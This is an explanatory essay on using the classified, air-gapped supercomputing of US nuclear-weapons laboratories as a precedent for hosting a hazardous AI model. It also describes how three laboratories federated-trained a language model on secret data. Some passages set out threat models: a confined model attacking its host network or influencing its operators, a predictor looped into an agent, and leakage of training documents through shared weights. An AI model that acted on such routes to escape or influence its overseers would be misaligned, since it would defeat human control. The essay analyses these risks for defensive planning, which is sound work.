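# Classified nuclear-weapons supercomputing as a precedent for hosting hazardous AI models

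## Weapons simulation without testing, and why it is compared with hosting hazardous AI

Stockpile stewardship is the United States program that keeps nuclear weapons safe and reliable without nuclear test explosions, largely through simulation. Cleared staff at the three weapons laboratories (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) run secret software on air-gapped supercomputers, which have no connection to the internet or to any unclassified network. AI developers may face a similar problem if they build a model that is too dangerous to release but still worth using, and the laboratories have worked with tools of roughly that sort for decades. OpenAI has already put one of its models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos. The laboratories' value as a precedent depends on how closely a hazardous model resembles weapons software. It also depends on how much isolation reduces a system's usefulness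 and its scrutiny by people who neither built it nor answer to those who run it.

### The end of testing

For 47 years, the United States relied mainly on explosive tests to find out whether its nuclear weapons worked. Larzelere (2009) counts more than 1,000 full-scale tests in *Delivering Insight*, a history that Lawrence Livermore commissioned. The last was Divider, in September 1992, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia's heritage in Advanced Simulation and Computing* (2024). President George H. W. Bush began a moratorium that October. President Clinton extended it in 1993 and in August 1995 endorsed a treaty that would ban nuclear explosions of any size, but the Senate never ratified it.

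After nuclear testing ended, the directors of the three laboratories still had to tell the President every year whether the arsenal was safe and would perform as expected. The weapons were getting older than their designers had planned, and they could not be replaced because work on new designs had been halted. Many spare parts also could not be identical to the originals because the factories had changed. Larzelere compares this to requiring car engineers to guarantee every car in a fleet without allowing them to drive any of them.

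Stewardship, which began in 1994, had three parts: new facilities for experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion, closer inspection of ageing weapons, and a large increase in computer simulation. The simulation work became the Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI), which received its first budget, $85 million, in 1995. In 1994 Victor Reis, who ran the Department of Energy's weapons program, told a workshop that the laboratories had "a 10-year window". The weapons and the staff were both ageing, which set the deadline. Comparing the new simulations with the records of old tests required people who understood those records because they had taken part in the tests, and most of them would retire within a decade.

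ASCI spent over $5.2 billion in its first ten years. In 2000 it moved to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a new agency within the Department of Energy, and it later became the Advanced Simulation and Computing program (ASC). Larzelere dates the new name to 2002 and says that the "I" stayed in the acronym until 2005, while Russell (2015), in *‘ASCI’ Turns 20; David Turek Offers IBM Retrospective*, dates the whole change to 2005. The program's purpose stayed the same under both names. NNSA's *About ASC* describes that purpose as a shift from "test-based confidence to simulation-based confidence".

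### What a weapons code computes

A weapons code is a program that simulates how a nuclear weapon or its parts behave. The weapon has three main elements. Its engineering components prevent it from going off by accident and make it go off when required. The primary produces the first nuclear explosion. Its energy then ignites thermonuclear fuel in the secondary, which produces a much larger explosion.

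A common way to simulate a nuclear weapon is to divide it into a mesh of small cells. For each cell, the program stores quantities such as pressure, temperature and density. It uses the equations of physics to calculate how those quantities change over a very short interval, updates every cell, and repeats this for the next interval. Smaller cells and shorter intervals make the result more accurate but require more computing. The range of timescales also makes simulation difficult, because some stages of a detonation last billionths of a second while components age over years.

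Before ASCI, the laboratories mostly simulated weapons in one or two dimensions and assumed that the weapons were symmetrical. That assumption fails as weapons age, because cracks and patches of corrosion are not symmetrical. Siegfried Hecker, then director of Los Alamos, told Congress in 1996 that the three-dimensional calculations would take 100 years on the computers of the time. Livermore had estimated that it needed 100 trillion operations per second, over 7,000 times what its best computer could do. It got a machine of that speed in 2005. By then the laboratories had simulated a primary explosion in three dimensions (in fiscal year 2000), a secondary (2001) and the two together (2002).

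Because a program can run to the end and still be wrong, ASC staff separate verification, which is checking that the code solves its equations correctly, from validation, which is checking that those equations are the right ones for the physical event. Validation used to be fairly easy. Randy Christensen of Livermore recalled that when a simulation disagreed with an underground test, the designers adjusted numerical "knobs" until it agreed. After 1992 the laboratories got no new full-scale results. They could still test materials and components, but their only data on a whole exploding weapon came from earlier tests.

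This dependence on the archive helps to explain why both the codes and the test data are secret. US law treats nuclear-weapons information as Restricted Data, secret from the moment it exists. A working simulation needs a description of the weapon, and its adjustable parameters may reflect some of what past explosions revealed. The test records show how real designs performed. A foreign designer with only a code would have trouble knowing when to trust its results, but adding the records would give him much of what the United States learned from its tests. The secrecy also prevents ordinary scientific review, and Larzelere notes that Livermore and Los Alamos have had to review each other's work instead. Livermore still runs such codes out of reach of outside networks on El Capitan, its current weapons supercomputer.

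### A model that answers and does not act

Most worry about advanced AI concerns agents, which pursue goals by taking actions. A scientific predictor, by contrast, is an AI model that answers scientific questions with predictions and takes no actions of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for building one and calls its design "Scientist AI". The design was a research plan at publication, so the case for its safety rests on arguments about the design.

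The design has two components. A world model takes in observations and generates theories that would explain them, each with a probability. An inference machine then takes a question X and a candidate answer Y and returns the probability that Y is true. X might describe an alloy and a temperature, for example, and Y might be the claim that the alloy cracks. The machine does not pick one favourite theory. It lets every theory T contribute in proportion to how well the data D support it, which in standard Bayesian notation looks like this:

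$$P(Y \mid X, D) = \sum_T P(Y \mid X, T)\,P(T \mid D)$$

A real system could not carry out this sum exactly, so a neural network would approximate it.

Bengio and colleagues argue that Scientist AI would be safer than an agent. They divide agency into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, the range of things a system can do in the world. In their view, an AI system needs all three to pose the dangers they describe, and removing any one would remove most of the risk of losing control. Scientist AI keeps the intelligence, but it has no goals by design, outputs only a probability, and carries no memory from one question to the next. With perfect training, each consistent question would have exactly one correct output, so the system could not choose an answer to influence events. Bengio and colleagues concede that a trained network only comes close to this, and that how agency might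 return needs more research.

A predictor that takes no actions can still give harmful answers. Bengio and colleagues themselves list designing bioweapons and optimizing explosives among the possible misuses. A person with a candidate design could ask how likely it is to work, alter it, and ask again. The person would still supply the intention and do the building, but the predictor would replace experiments that take money and time and might attract attention. A weapons code helps a weapon designer in the same way, and the fact that it takes no actions either is not a reason to publish it.

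A user can also turn the predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve some goal, carrying it out, and including the result in the next question. Ordinary software could run this loop. Bengio and colleagues propose a guardrail against both kinds of misuse, in which a second copy of the system estimates the probability that an answer will lead to harm. The guardrail withholds the answer if that estimate exceeds a set threshold. Because they do not think technical measures are enough, they also call for law, treaties, and security measures around the use of the system. The weapons laboratories have long experience with such security measures.

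### What an air gap can and cannot prevent

Someone who proposes to confine an AI model may be worried that an outsider or insider will steal its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), that a permitted user will obtain a harmful answer, or that the model itself will attack the system that holds it. An air gap protects against some of these hazards much better than others.

An air gap is most clearly useful against remote theft. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model and can remove its guardrails, and if the machine is connected to an outside network, the thief can be in another country. An air gap prevents this, but it does not stop an employee from carrying the file out, and it only partly protects against equipment that someone tampered with before delivery. Air-gapped sites can still exchange data over encrypted classified lines, and all three weapons laboratories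 ran secret codes on the 2005 machine at Livermore.

An air gap alone offers almost no protection against harmful answers. Authorized users are inside it, where they can read an answer on a screen and remember it after they leave. Any protection comes from the measures that usually accompany an air gap: background checks, limits on who may see what, records of use, and perhaps a filter on the answers. Most of these work by limiting the number of users or the questions they may ask, so each gain in safety makes the model less useful for science.

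An air gap protects against only some attacks by the model. Without an outside connection, the model cannot send copies of itself over the internet or break into a distant company. But the gap does not protect the machines inside the host network, which in a weapons laboratory may hold some of the country's most sensitive information. Bengio and colleagues point out that an AI system confined to a sandbox, a closed computing environment, can still have effects through its human operators. Even a system that only makes predictions influences the people who read them, and some predictions come true because people believe them. One remedy Bengio and colleagues suggest is to ask the system what would happen if nobody ever saw its answer.

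This third hazard should be the smallest for a predictor without goals, provided that the design works and nobody runs the model in a loop that lets it take actions. The weapons precedent offers little guidance on it anyway. Programs that simulate shock waves don't try to escape, so the security arrangements guard against spies and careless or disloyal staff.

### Secret content and hazardous capability

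The biggest weakness in the analogy is that isolating a hazardous AI model may not keep others from building an equivalent. A weapons code is secret because it contains facts about designs and tests from a closed program. If those facts stay inside, a rival has to work them out again, probably without a comparable record of explosions to check against. A model trained largely on public data may contain no secrets. It is hazardous because of what it can do with that data, and another developer with enough data and computing power may train its equal. Bengio and colleagues describe companies and states as competing hard to build the most capable systems, so a developer that isolates its model cannot count on the others to stop.

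Isolation would then gain time. How much depends on how far the isolated model is ahead of its rivals and on what other developers do with those rival models, and the history of nuclear secrecy is a poor guide to either. The time could still be useful, for instance for preparing defences against whatever the model makes easier.

The distinction is not always clear. Other countries built nuclear weapons of their own, so secrecy about content has also provided a delay rather than permanent safety. A model trained on classified test data would have secret content in the full sense. And because Restricted Data covers weapons information regardless of who produced it, a correct design from a publicly trained model could in principle count as Restricted Data too.

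The two tools also have different users. A weapons code serves one government program, and scientists outside it lose little by not having it. Bengio and colleagues want their predictor to speed up research in general, with healthcare among the fields that benefit most. If the model were confined to a laboratory network, most of its intended users couldn't use it, including many independent specialists who might notice where its predictions were wrong.

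Five questions put the weapons laboratories and the AI developers on a common footing:

- What did the arrangement protect? It may have been a design, a record of tests, a program or a set of weights, and the loss of one need not mean the loss of the others.
- From whom? A foreign intelligence service, a dishonest employee and the model itself call for different defences.
- Who could use the protected thing, and for what work?
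- Who could check it, and did any of them stand outside the organization that ran it?
- What did the protection cost, in money and delay, and in research that nobody was able to do?

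## El Capitan: how a weapons supercomputer is cut off from outside networks

El Capitan, Livermore's current weapons supercomputer, is a good example of how an air gap works day to day, because Livermore publishes the user manuals for the networks around it. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built the machine from more than 11,000 nodes, each a powerful computer with AMD processors. It cost about $600 million, according to Live Science's *World's fastest supercomputer 'El Capitan' goes online*. In November 2024 the TOP500 organization, which ranks supercomputers, verified its speed at 1.742 exaflops (quintillion calculations per second), and NNSA (2024) announced that it was the fastest in the world. The machine was still on an open network then and held no classified data.

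### Testing in the open, then disconnection

HPE delivered the processors between March and May 2024, and its own staff installed them. Livermore's system administrators got access in June. The first users followed, on the laboratory's most open network, and Livermore formally accepted the finished machine in October. *El Capitan Readiness L2 Summary* (LeGendre and Bertsch, 2025) records these dates and lists the programs run on the machine. They were standard test programs from cosmology, molecular dynamics and climate modelling, and the weapons program's main unclassified codes. One of those codes, Ares, simulated the mixing of fluids on a mesh of 97.5 billion cells. It ran four times as fast as a comparison run on Sierra, Livermore's previous flagship, using half as many nodes.

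During this period, engineers from HPE and AMD could examine a crashed program without anyone first checking whether it was classified. Unclassified research projects also ran on the machine, and one won the Gordon Bell Prize, a leading supercomputing award, in November 2025.

Salem reported in *Wrap up* (2024) that senior Livermore officials planned to move El Capitan to the classified network in mid-March 2025, and they kept to that date. LeGendre and Bertsch put the move in March, and their count of jobs on the open network stops on March 16. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's annual report (2026) implies March 2024, but that must be a misprint, since the first blades were only arriving then. Early users were running classified jobs by the summer of 2025, and El Capitan officially switched to classified production in September, after six months of preparation.

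Before a government network may handle protected information, a responsible official has to grant it an authority to operate, a formal finding that its security protections are good enough. Sandia National Laboratories said that approving a research network and moving its users across usually takes 18 to 24 months, although a team there did it in seven. El Capitan had an easier start because it joined an existing classified facility.

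Livermore had done the same with Sequoia, an IBM machine with roughly a hundredth of El Capitan's speed, which arrived in early 2012. Scientists from the three weapons laboratories used it for open research on turbulence, the metal tantalum and the electrical signals of the human heart, while IBM and laboratory staff debugged the machine. In April 2013 NNSA announced that Sequoia had completed its move to classified work (Johnston, 2013, *Sequoia supercomputer transitions to classified work*). The heart research continued on Vulcan, a smaller machine that stayed unclassified. Los Alamos later moved Venado, the supercomputer that holds OpenAI's model, from open to classified work as well.

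An AI host could copy only part of this sequence. Open testing of El Capitan put no secrets at risk because Livermore had not yet loaded the codes and data that contained them. A host of a hazardous model must protect the weights, which already exist while it is still testing its computers. It could test the hardware in the open with a harmless model, then disconnect the machine and load the dangerous one. However, it would find most of the faults specific to the dangerous model after disconnection, when far fewer people can help.

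### Three networks and a guarded room

Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory sorts its computers into zones by the most sensitive information each computer may hold. Its guide to these zones describes two unclassified zones for users, which share some storage, and a separate Secure Computing Facility for secret work. The laboratory's *Access Prerequisites* explains how users reach each of them.

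| Network | Most sensitive contents | How users reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Collaboration zone | Unclassified, including export-controlled data | Mostly over the public internet, with a login token |
| Restricted zone | Unclassified but sensitive nuclear information | Through the laboratory's private network, or an equivalent one at Los Alamos or Sandia |
| Secure Computing Facility | Secret Restricted Data | From a classified network |

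El Capitan began in the collaboration zone and is now in the Secure Computing Facility, which may hold material classified no higher than Secret.

Even between its two unclassified zones, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory restricts which machines can open connections. Under the rules in its *Accessing the Collaboration and Restricted Zones*, a machine in the restricted zone may connect to one in the collaboration zone, but not the reverse. According to a technical bulletin from the laboratory, it introduced this split because it wanted to work more with outside partners. Those partners can use the collaboration zone without having access to the restricted zone.

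The Secure Computing Facility is physically separate from both. Guards and locked doors matter as much as network separation, because someone could photograph a screen and take data out without a network connection. A reporter who attended El Capitan's dedication in January 2025 had to submit his details in advance, wear a badge and follow an escort. He wrote in ServeTheHome's *They Let Me Bring a Camera Into a Top Classified US Supercomputer* (2025) that phones and other electronics are normally banned from the machine room. Livermore made an exception that day because the secret work had not begun. Staff without a classified connection in their own offices can book time in shared offices elsewhere on the site, which have workstations connected to the secret machines.

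Although El Capitan is air-gapped, staff at Los Alamos and Sandia can log in to it from classified networks at their own sites. Equipment there encrypts the data before it leaves the guarded buildings, and matching equipment at Livermore decrypts it, so anyone who taps the line between the sites cannot read it. NNSA is extending this kind of sharing through the Enterprise Secure Network Hub, a central classified computing environment with its main data center at Livermore. Lynx, a Livermore cluster of 952 nodes, will also handle some classified work, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lynx supercomputing cluster enters production at Lawrence Livermore*.

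The protected area therefore spans several sites in different states. Each site has a guarded perimeter, and encrypted lines connect them. Connecting the sites makes the machine much more useful, but a careless or disloyal user at any site is already past the air gap, and an intruder who got into one site's classified network would have a route toward the others.

### Getting software in and keeping the machine running

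A supercomputer needs new software all the time, so Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory has to let files in. They usually enter through an electronic link that carries data only toward the secret side. According to the laboratory's file-transfer manual, files typically arrive within 10 to 15 minutes, and any user of the secret machines can get permission to send them. For very large transfers, operators use a slower method, copying the files to tape and carrying the tape across.

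The Secure Computing Facility is connected to an unclassified network by a link that carries data only inward. This suits an organization whose main worry is losing secrets, but it allows sabotage through tampered files. The manual makes each user responsible for checking the files they send for viruses and other malicious programs. Such a program could damage results or spread inside the secret network, though it could not use the link to send anything back.

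System software gets more careful treatment than users' files. Livermore maintains its own version of Linux for the three weapons laboratories and controls when and how it changes. In Auten and Epperly's *The Road to El Capitan*, Brian Behlendorf, who led the work on data storage, explains that Livermore will test updates on Hetchy, a small machine of the same design, before they reach El Capitan. This kind of preparation requires additional machines. Before El Capitan arrived, Livermore put similar early machines on the restricted, collaboration and secret networks, as the laboratory's *CORAL-2 EAS-3 Deployment* records. Sandia has another test machine of identical design, El Dorado.

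The laboratory still needs its suppliers after the machine is disconnected. Auten and Epperly describe how large simulation codes often break compilers, the programs that translate human-written code into instructions for the processor. The people who can repair a compiler often work for its supplier, but the code that broke it may be secret. To see that code, an engineer from HPE or AMD needs a clearance and a reason for access. Otherwise, laboratory staff have to write a harmless program that triggers the same fault and send that out. Livermore's compiler team lists this problem, which ordinary customers do not face, among the difficulties of classified machines.

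Broken parts cause a similar problem. El Capitan has storage units called Rabbits next to its processors, which can save snapshots of a running calculation so that it can resume after a crash. Unlike ordinary memory chips, storage drives keep their contents when the power goes off, so a failed drive could contain part of a weapon simulation. Returning it to the manufacturer as usual would take secrets out of the building. Classified computing facilities generally guard such drives and then destroy them. A host would have to do the same with any drive that had held a hazardous model's weights.

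The one-way link would let an AI developer install a new version of the model, or a better filter for its answers, on the day it was ready, but information about how the model behaved could not easily come out. AI companies look for misuse and malfunctions in the records of what people ask and what the model answers. On the classified system, only cleared staff could read those records, and they would have to look for problems themselves or put each finding through the review for outgoing information.

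### From a simulation to a published paper

Files leave the Secure Computing Facility only on tape that an operator carries by hand, a method that a technical bulletin from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calls "sneakernet". A Livermore physicist who uses El Capitan to simulate how a shock wave deforms a metal therefore can't email herself a table of the results, even if she believes it contains nothing secret and wants to publish it.

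A user needs permission to send any files out, and most users never get it. The request form asks what kinds of files she wants to move, and her division leader or department head must approve it. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *File Interchange Service (FIS)* (2025), the form also asks for her clearance level and requires an approved plan. She must renew this permission every year, whereas permission to send files in lasts indefinitely.

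The table must be a text file. Reviewers reject binary files, which people cannot read directly, and images and films go through a separate process. The physicist places the table in a special directory and then contacts a derivative classifier, a person trained to decide whether a document contains secrets by applying existing classification rules. Her organization assigns her to a particular group of classifiers, so she cannot search for a lenient one. Each classifier in the group must be able to judge the work of everyone assigned to it.

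Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's published instructions for reviewers describe the next steps. The classifier moves the file to an area the physicist can't reach, so she can't alter it during the check. He reads it, usually after discussing it with her, and then a second classifier must confirm his judgment. If either finds a secret, the software deletes the file and overwrites the space it occupied. If both approve, operators put the file on a tape and carry the tape to the unclassified side, where the physicist can collect it.

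Livermore's manual gives one to two hours for that last step, which begins after the review has ended. It gives no figure for the review, which must vary widely in length, because a short table takes minutes to read and a long data file could take days. The published time also leaves out the later steps, in which the physicist writes her paper, the laboratory reviews the manuscript before its release, and the journal sends it to referees. The referees check whether the science is right, which is not part of the classifiers' check for secrecy, but they see only the results that the classifiers cleared. They can't rerun the code, and they can't ask for the raw output if it is secret.

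Livermore Vine's *The fastest in the world* (2025) reports that Livermore keeps an unclassified twin of El Capitan, Tuolumne, for open science. A physicist who doesn't need secret data would do better to work there, because the results never have to be moved off a secret network.

### Amazon and the secret cloud

HPE supplied El Capitan, but the laboratory runs it. On June 30, 2026, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for Secret/Restricted Data, created with Amazon Web Services (AWS), which may have a larger role in it than HPE has in El Capitan. The cloud is the first with "enterprise authorization" to process such data, an approval that applies across NNSA's sites. Staff at the laboratories and weapons factories are to use it for design work, simulation and data analysis. It will also run NNSA's first projects under the Genesis Mission, a national program created by presidential order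 in November 2025 to speed up scientific discovery with AI.

In an ordinary commercial cloud, the provider owns the computers, replaces broken ones, updates the underlying software and monitors for faults. If the secret cloud works like this, a company now operates isolated machines instead of only selling them, and NNSA has to trust its staff. The extent of the change is uncertain, because NNSA did not say in its announcement where the computers are or who maintains them. But David Appel, an AWS vice president, referred to the company's "purpose-built government cloud infrastructure", which suggests that AWS provides more than software.

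The people who know best how to run a large AI model usually work for the company that trained it, and a laboratory that received only the weights of a hazardous model would have to build up that skill. If the company operated part of the isolated system, it could keep its specialists close to the model. But the host would have more insiders to vet, and the company might end up supplying the model, running it and reporting on how well it behaved. Livermore's own staff can test an HPE machine without HPE's agreement. A host would want the same freedom to test a model, because nobody outside could check the company's reports once the model was isolated.

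### Thousands of answers a day

El Capitan can run 3,000 standard three-dimensional simulations in a day, or 170 at high resolution. Classifiers can keep up with reviewing outgoing material because very little of this output leaves the secret side. Weapons designers study the results there, and the work they base on them, such as an assessment of an ageing warhead, goes mostly to other people with clearances.

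A scientific predictor could be hosted this way if all its users worked inside the air-gapped network. A cleared chemist could ask it a thousand questions, pick the three most promising compounds and submit one page for review. The review would then take a few hours per project, but it would not cover what she remembers of the other answers.

If scientists elsewhere are to use the model, each answer has to cross the gap, and Livermore's method becomes very labor-intensive. If two reviewers each spent five minutes on every answer, 3,000 answers a day would require 500 hours of reading, or full-time work for more than 60 people. Five minutes may be too low an estimate. A predictor of the kind that Bengio and colleagues propose returns only a probability, and a reviewer who sees "0.93" learns nothing without also understanding the question, which may itself contain the dangerous part, such as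 a design for a toxin that the user wants to improve.

The delay would most affect research done in rounds. A biologist might ask for a prediction, test it in the lab and use the result to choose her next question. Her questions could enter the system within 15 minutes, but every answer would have to wait for review. If each review took one working day, a project with 100 rounds would spend about five months waiting. She could reduce the number of rounds by asking for many predictions at once, but she would then have to choose most of her questions before seeing any results.

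Reviewers of a hazardous model's output would also lack much of what makes review workable for weapons computing. A derivative classifier applies rules that specify which facts about nuclear weapons are secret. Nobody has a comparably complete list of scientific answers that are too dangerous to release, and a model is most valuable when its answers are new. Some harmful projects would consist entirely of innocent-looking steps, so a reviewer would need to keep track of each user's earlier requests. Livermore requires reviewers to be competent in everything their group submits. Under that rule, a general scientific model would need specialists in many fields, and they would see the most dangerous answers, including the ones they refused to release.

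A software filter could pass routine answers immediately and leave only the doubtful ones to people, which would reduce the staff needed to a manageable number. Safety would then depend mainly on the filter, which a developer can also use on a model that isn't air-gapped.

The rules on outgoing files would do much better at protecting the weights. A large model's weights are an enormous binary file, and Livermore's reviewers reject binary files of any size. Someone could rewrite the numbers as text, but the result would fill far more pages than two people could read and would not resemble anything a scientist normally sends. To steal the weights, an insider would have to avoid the official route and carry out a drive or tape. Los Alamos had repeated trouble keeping track of such objects between 1999 and 2006.

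## Need-to-know: from weapons codes to a language model shared by three laboratories

El Capitan's isolation keeps outsiders away from the weapons codes, but it does not limit what people inside the laboratories' classified networks can see, and most of them do not need most of the secrets there. To restrict their access, the Department of Energy relies on a law that defines the secrets, on clearances, and on a separate judgement about what each person needs for their work. Officials wrote these rules for documents and programs, which they can restrict one at a time. The three weapons laboratories have since trained a language model together, and the information in it is much harder to separate.

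### Secret from the moment it exists

Unlike most US government secrets, nuclear-weapons information is secret without an official having to classify it. *Security Classification of Information*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, recounts how Congress kept the strict wartime controls of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, in the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 and named the protected information Restricted Data. The current definition, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), begins with "all data concerning the design, manufacture, or utilization of atomic weapons". It also covers the production of special nuclear material, such as plutonium, and its use to generate energy. Information stays in the category until officials remove it.

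Lawyers call this information "born secret" because nobody has to classify it first. The words "all data" include data produced outside the government, so a professor who used library books to work out a better way to ignite a secondary might have produced Restricted Data. Ordinary classification, which rests on a presidential order, applies only to information that the government owns, produces or controls.

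In practice the department treats private authors more gently. Officials presume that new information fitting the definition is secret until the department's Director of Classification has ruled on it. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Energy can decide that privately produced information is Restricted Data, and they must do so personally and in writing. The department then has to announce in the Federal Register that it has made such a decision, though it need not give details, according to the copy of the rule in CustomsMobile's *Can information generated by private entities*. Having one of two senior officials decide each case is suitable for an occasional manuscript, but would be much less so for an AI service that produces millions of answers a day.

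### Clearance, compartment and need

The U.S. Department of Energy grants two clearances, Q and the lower L. Its order *Control of Nuclear Weapon Data* (2026), approved on August 5, lets L holders see Restricted Data only at the lowest level, Confidential. Secret and Top Secret Restricted Data require a Q, or a military clearance with extra nuclear briefings. Foreign nationals can see weapon data only under formal agreements between governments.

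Before an applicant receives a Q clearance, investigators examine their past jobs, finances and foreign contacts, which usually takes months. A laboratory can accept that delay when it hires someone for a twenty-year career, but a biologist who wanted to use a hazardous AI model for one project might wait longer for the clearance than the project would last. Most specialists in other countries could not apply.

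Some weapon data needs further permission. The department puts it in numbered compartments called Sigmas, of which three remain active:

- Sigma 14 covers weaknesses that could let someone set off a US weapon without authority, or stop the military from using one.
- Sigma 15 covers the design of the systems that prevent unauthorized use.
- Sigma 20 covers improvised nuclear devices, the kind a terrorist group might try to build.

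Until August 2026, weapons codes belonged to a compartment called Sigma 18, which held the complete designs of primaries and secondaries along with design codes in one, two and three dimensions. The department worried that a country with this information could build a credible weapon from a proven American design with little or no testing. The Department of Defense (2020) still listed Sigma 18 as active, but the new order abolishes it without giving a reason. The codes are still Restricted Data, and users must still have a clearance and a need to know.

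A 2011 order had already abolished ten Sigmas that sorted weapon data mostly by subject, such as metallurgy or production rates. The department therefore keeps special compartments only for information that a saboteur or terrorist could use fairly directly, and protects the rest under its general rules. The same approach may be sensible for an AI host, since every extra compartment needs its own access list and someone to maintain it.

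Suppose a Sandia physicist with a Q clearance wants to know how a burst of radiation would heat one of Sandia's components, and the best program for this is a Livermore code. Her clearance makes her eligible to use the code but does not entitle her to it. She must also need weapon data for her work, and this information in particular. Contractors run both laboratories, and the U.S. Department of Energy requires the security authority at each contractor site to confirm its own employees' clearance and need. A security office can hardly judge whether a heating problem calls for one code over another, so it presumably relies on her manager, who knows the task, and on the Livermore team that maintains the code.

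Livermore's staff must check the recipient's clearance and need to know again before they send her anything. If her calculation includes the weapon parts that prevent unauthorized use, she also needs a Sigma 15 authorization. Under the U.S. Department of Energy's *Protection of Use Control Vulnerabilities and Designs* (2026), an official called the Use Control Site Coordinator approves it. She can qualify for the authorization if her job generally requires Sigma 15 data, but she also needs a specific reason for each document she reads or discussion she joins.

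Once she has permission, she can log in over the encrypted line from Sandia. Livermore could let her run the program without letting her read its source code or the descriptions of other warheads. The department allows weapon data only on networks that can enforce such restrictions. This works because the program, the warhead descriptions and the results are separate files, each with its own list of readers. It does not stop a permitted reader from copying a file, which was the central problem in the Wen Ho Lee case at Los Alamos.

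The people who approve her request also know roughly what she will get, because they know what the code calculates and can look at the warhead description she wants to use. The host of a general scientific predictor would know much less. A chemist who gets access to study batteries could also ask about nerve agents, so the host would have to judge her need to know for each question or limit the model to her field.

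### The Progressive case and model weights

The government has tested the born-secret rule against a private author in court only once. In 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, prepared an article for the magazine *The Progressive* on how a hydrogen bomb works. He had used public sources, interviews and visits to weapons factories, and had no access to classified documents, but the government argued that the article contained Restricted Data.

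In March, Judge Robert Warren barred the magazine from printing the article. He accepted that it was probably not a do-it-yourself guide. But he thought that wrongly allowing publication could help another country get the hydrogen bomb, which would be worse than wrongly restricting the press. The magazine appealed. In September, before the appeals court had ruled, a newspaper in the same state published a letter by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, containing much of the same information. The government dropped its case, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November.

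No higher court ever decided whether the government can use the born-secret rule to stop a private author from publishing without violating the First Amendment. The government delayed publication for about six months, but the delay ended when a second person worked from similar sources. Isolating a model trained on public data could fail in the same way if someone else trained a similar model.

The rule might apply to model weights. The Code of Federal Regulations distinguishes information, meaning facts or knowledge, from matter, the physical or electronic form that carries it. Classified matter is anything that "contains or reveals classified information". A file of weights is electronic matter. If a developer trained a model on public physics and users could get a correct warhead design by asking for it, the department could argue that the file reveals the design, much as an encrypted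 document reveals its contents to anyone with the key.

The counterargument is that the model may work out the design afresh, as a good physicist might, and a physicist's education is not considered classified. The definition Congress wrote covers data, which is different from an ability to produce data. The government would have a stronger case against a model that recites a complete design on request than against one that contributes a few steps to an expert's long calculation. The government would still need the Secretary's written decision, and the developer could raise the free-speech question in court again.

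Even a broad reading of the law would cover only nuclear subjects. A model that designs toxins might be more dangerous, but it contains no data about atomic weapons, so Congress would have to create a new category, which would be hard to define. A researcher can recognize a warhead design by its subject, but developers often discover a hazardous capability only by testing a model they have already trained. Under a strict born-secret rule, they would have been holding secret material on an unapproved network since an unknown point in training.

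Classifying the weights would also exclude most people who might check the model. Independent testers would need clearances, and so would the developer's own engineers, some of whom are probably foreign nationals. Export controls are less drastic. The US government used them in June 2026 to make Anthropic close access to two of its models, according to Antipov (2026), in *Нейросети приравняли к атомной бомбе. Чего на самом деле боится американская разведка*.

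### How three laboratories trained one model

The weapons laboratories face a more immediate version of this question because they want models trained on their secrets. Commercial language models answer questions about weapons work poorly because the relevant documents have never been on the internet. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's ASC office, said the agency needs to train and retrain models "with our classified datasets". Sandia Lab News quoted him in *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*, which announced the prototype in December 2025. The model is named Chandler after an Arizona city that serves as a symbolic midpoint between the laboratories.

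Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models* gives the larger aim as shortening the modernization of nuclear weapons, which takes more than a decade. Each laboratory holds documents that it cannot easily share, so the laboratories used federated training, which moves the model and leaves the documents in place.

A central server sends each laboratory the same starting weights. Each laboratory trains its copy on its own documents, which changes the weights slightly, and sends the new weights back. The server averages them and sends out the result for the next round. In the standard version of the method, the average is

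$$w = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\, w_k$$

where $w_k$ stands for the weights from laboratory $k$, $n_k$ for the amount of data it trained on, and $N$ for the total across all laboratories. Carlson (2026), in *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs*, puts Sandia's first collection at about 150 million tokens, or word fragments. If Livermore had 300 million and Los Alamos 50 million, the server would multiply Sandia's weights by 0.3, Livermore's by 0.6 and Los Alamos's by 0.1 before adding them. The real collections are also uneven, and a laboratory with few documents would have little influence on the result.

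The team started with Llama 3 models, which Meta had released publicly, and continued their training. To test the method, it first used about two billion tokens of public research papers, divided equally among the laboratories, and compared the result with a model trained on all the papers in one place. For the version with eight billion weights, pooled training took 45 hours and federated training took 28, because the laboratories worked at the same time. Training on Sandia's third of the papers alone took 15 hours. The additional 13 hours of federated training came from coordinating the sites, and may include time that jobs spent waiting for a free machine.

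Carlson gives these times but no scores for answer quality. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that averaging can combine knowledge. It describes a separate experiment on four unclassified supercomputers, in which each site trained a model on a different branch of chemistry. Over eight rounds, error on test questions fell from 1.39 to 0.37 for the shared model, which did better than any site's own model.

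The weapons laboratories then moved their software to classified machines, including El Capitan, and trained models on their own data. Kotevska and colleagues call that data proprietary but do not say how much of it was secret. The software is available to anyone, so outsiders can repeat the test on public papers, but not the classified training.

### Why the weights are secret too

Federated training keeps each laboratory's documents on site, but the weights can carry some of their content out. If Livermore sends back new weights after a round, someone who has the old ones can calculate exactly what the round changed and search for text that would have caused that change. They can also test whether a particular passage was probably in the training data. Kotevska and colleagues cite earlier research that demonstrated both attacks. Language models can also memorize passages and repeat them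 when asked an ordinary question.

A laboratory that shares its weights may be sharing its documents with people who never had permission to read them. Normally a laboratory checks each recipient's need before sending a document. In federated training, it sends weights trained on all its documents, and the average of the laboratories' weights then goes to every participant. No single document owner can approve that exchange. The heads of the ASC program at the three laboratories signed a memorandum covering data management and the transfer of weights, and Sandia Lab News credits the memorandum with making the exchange possible.

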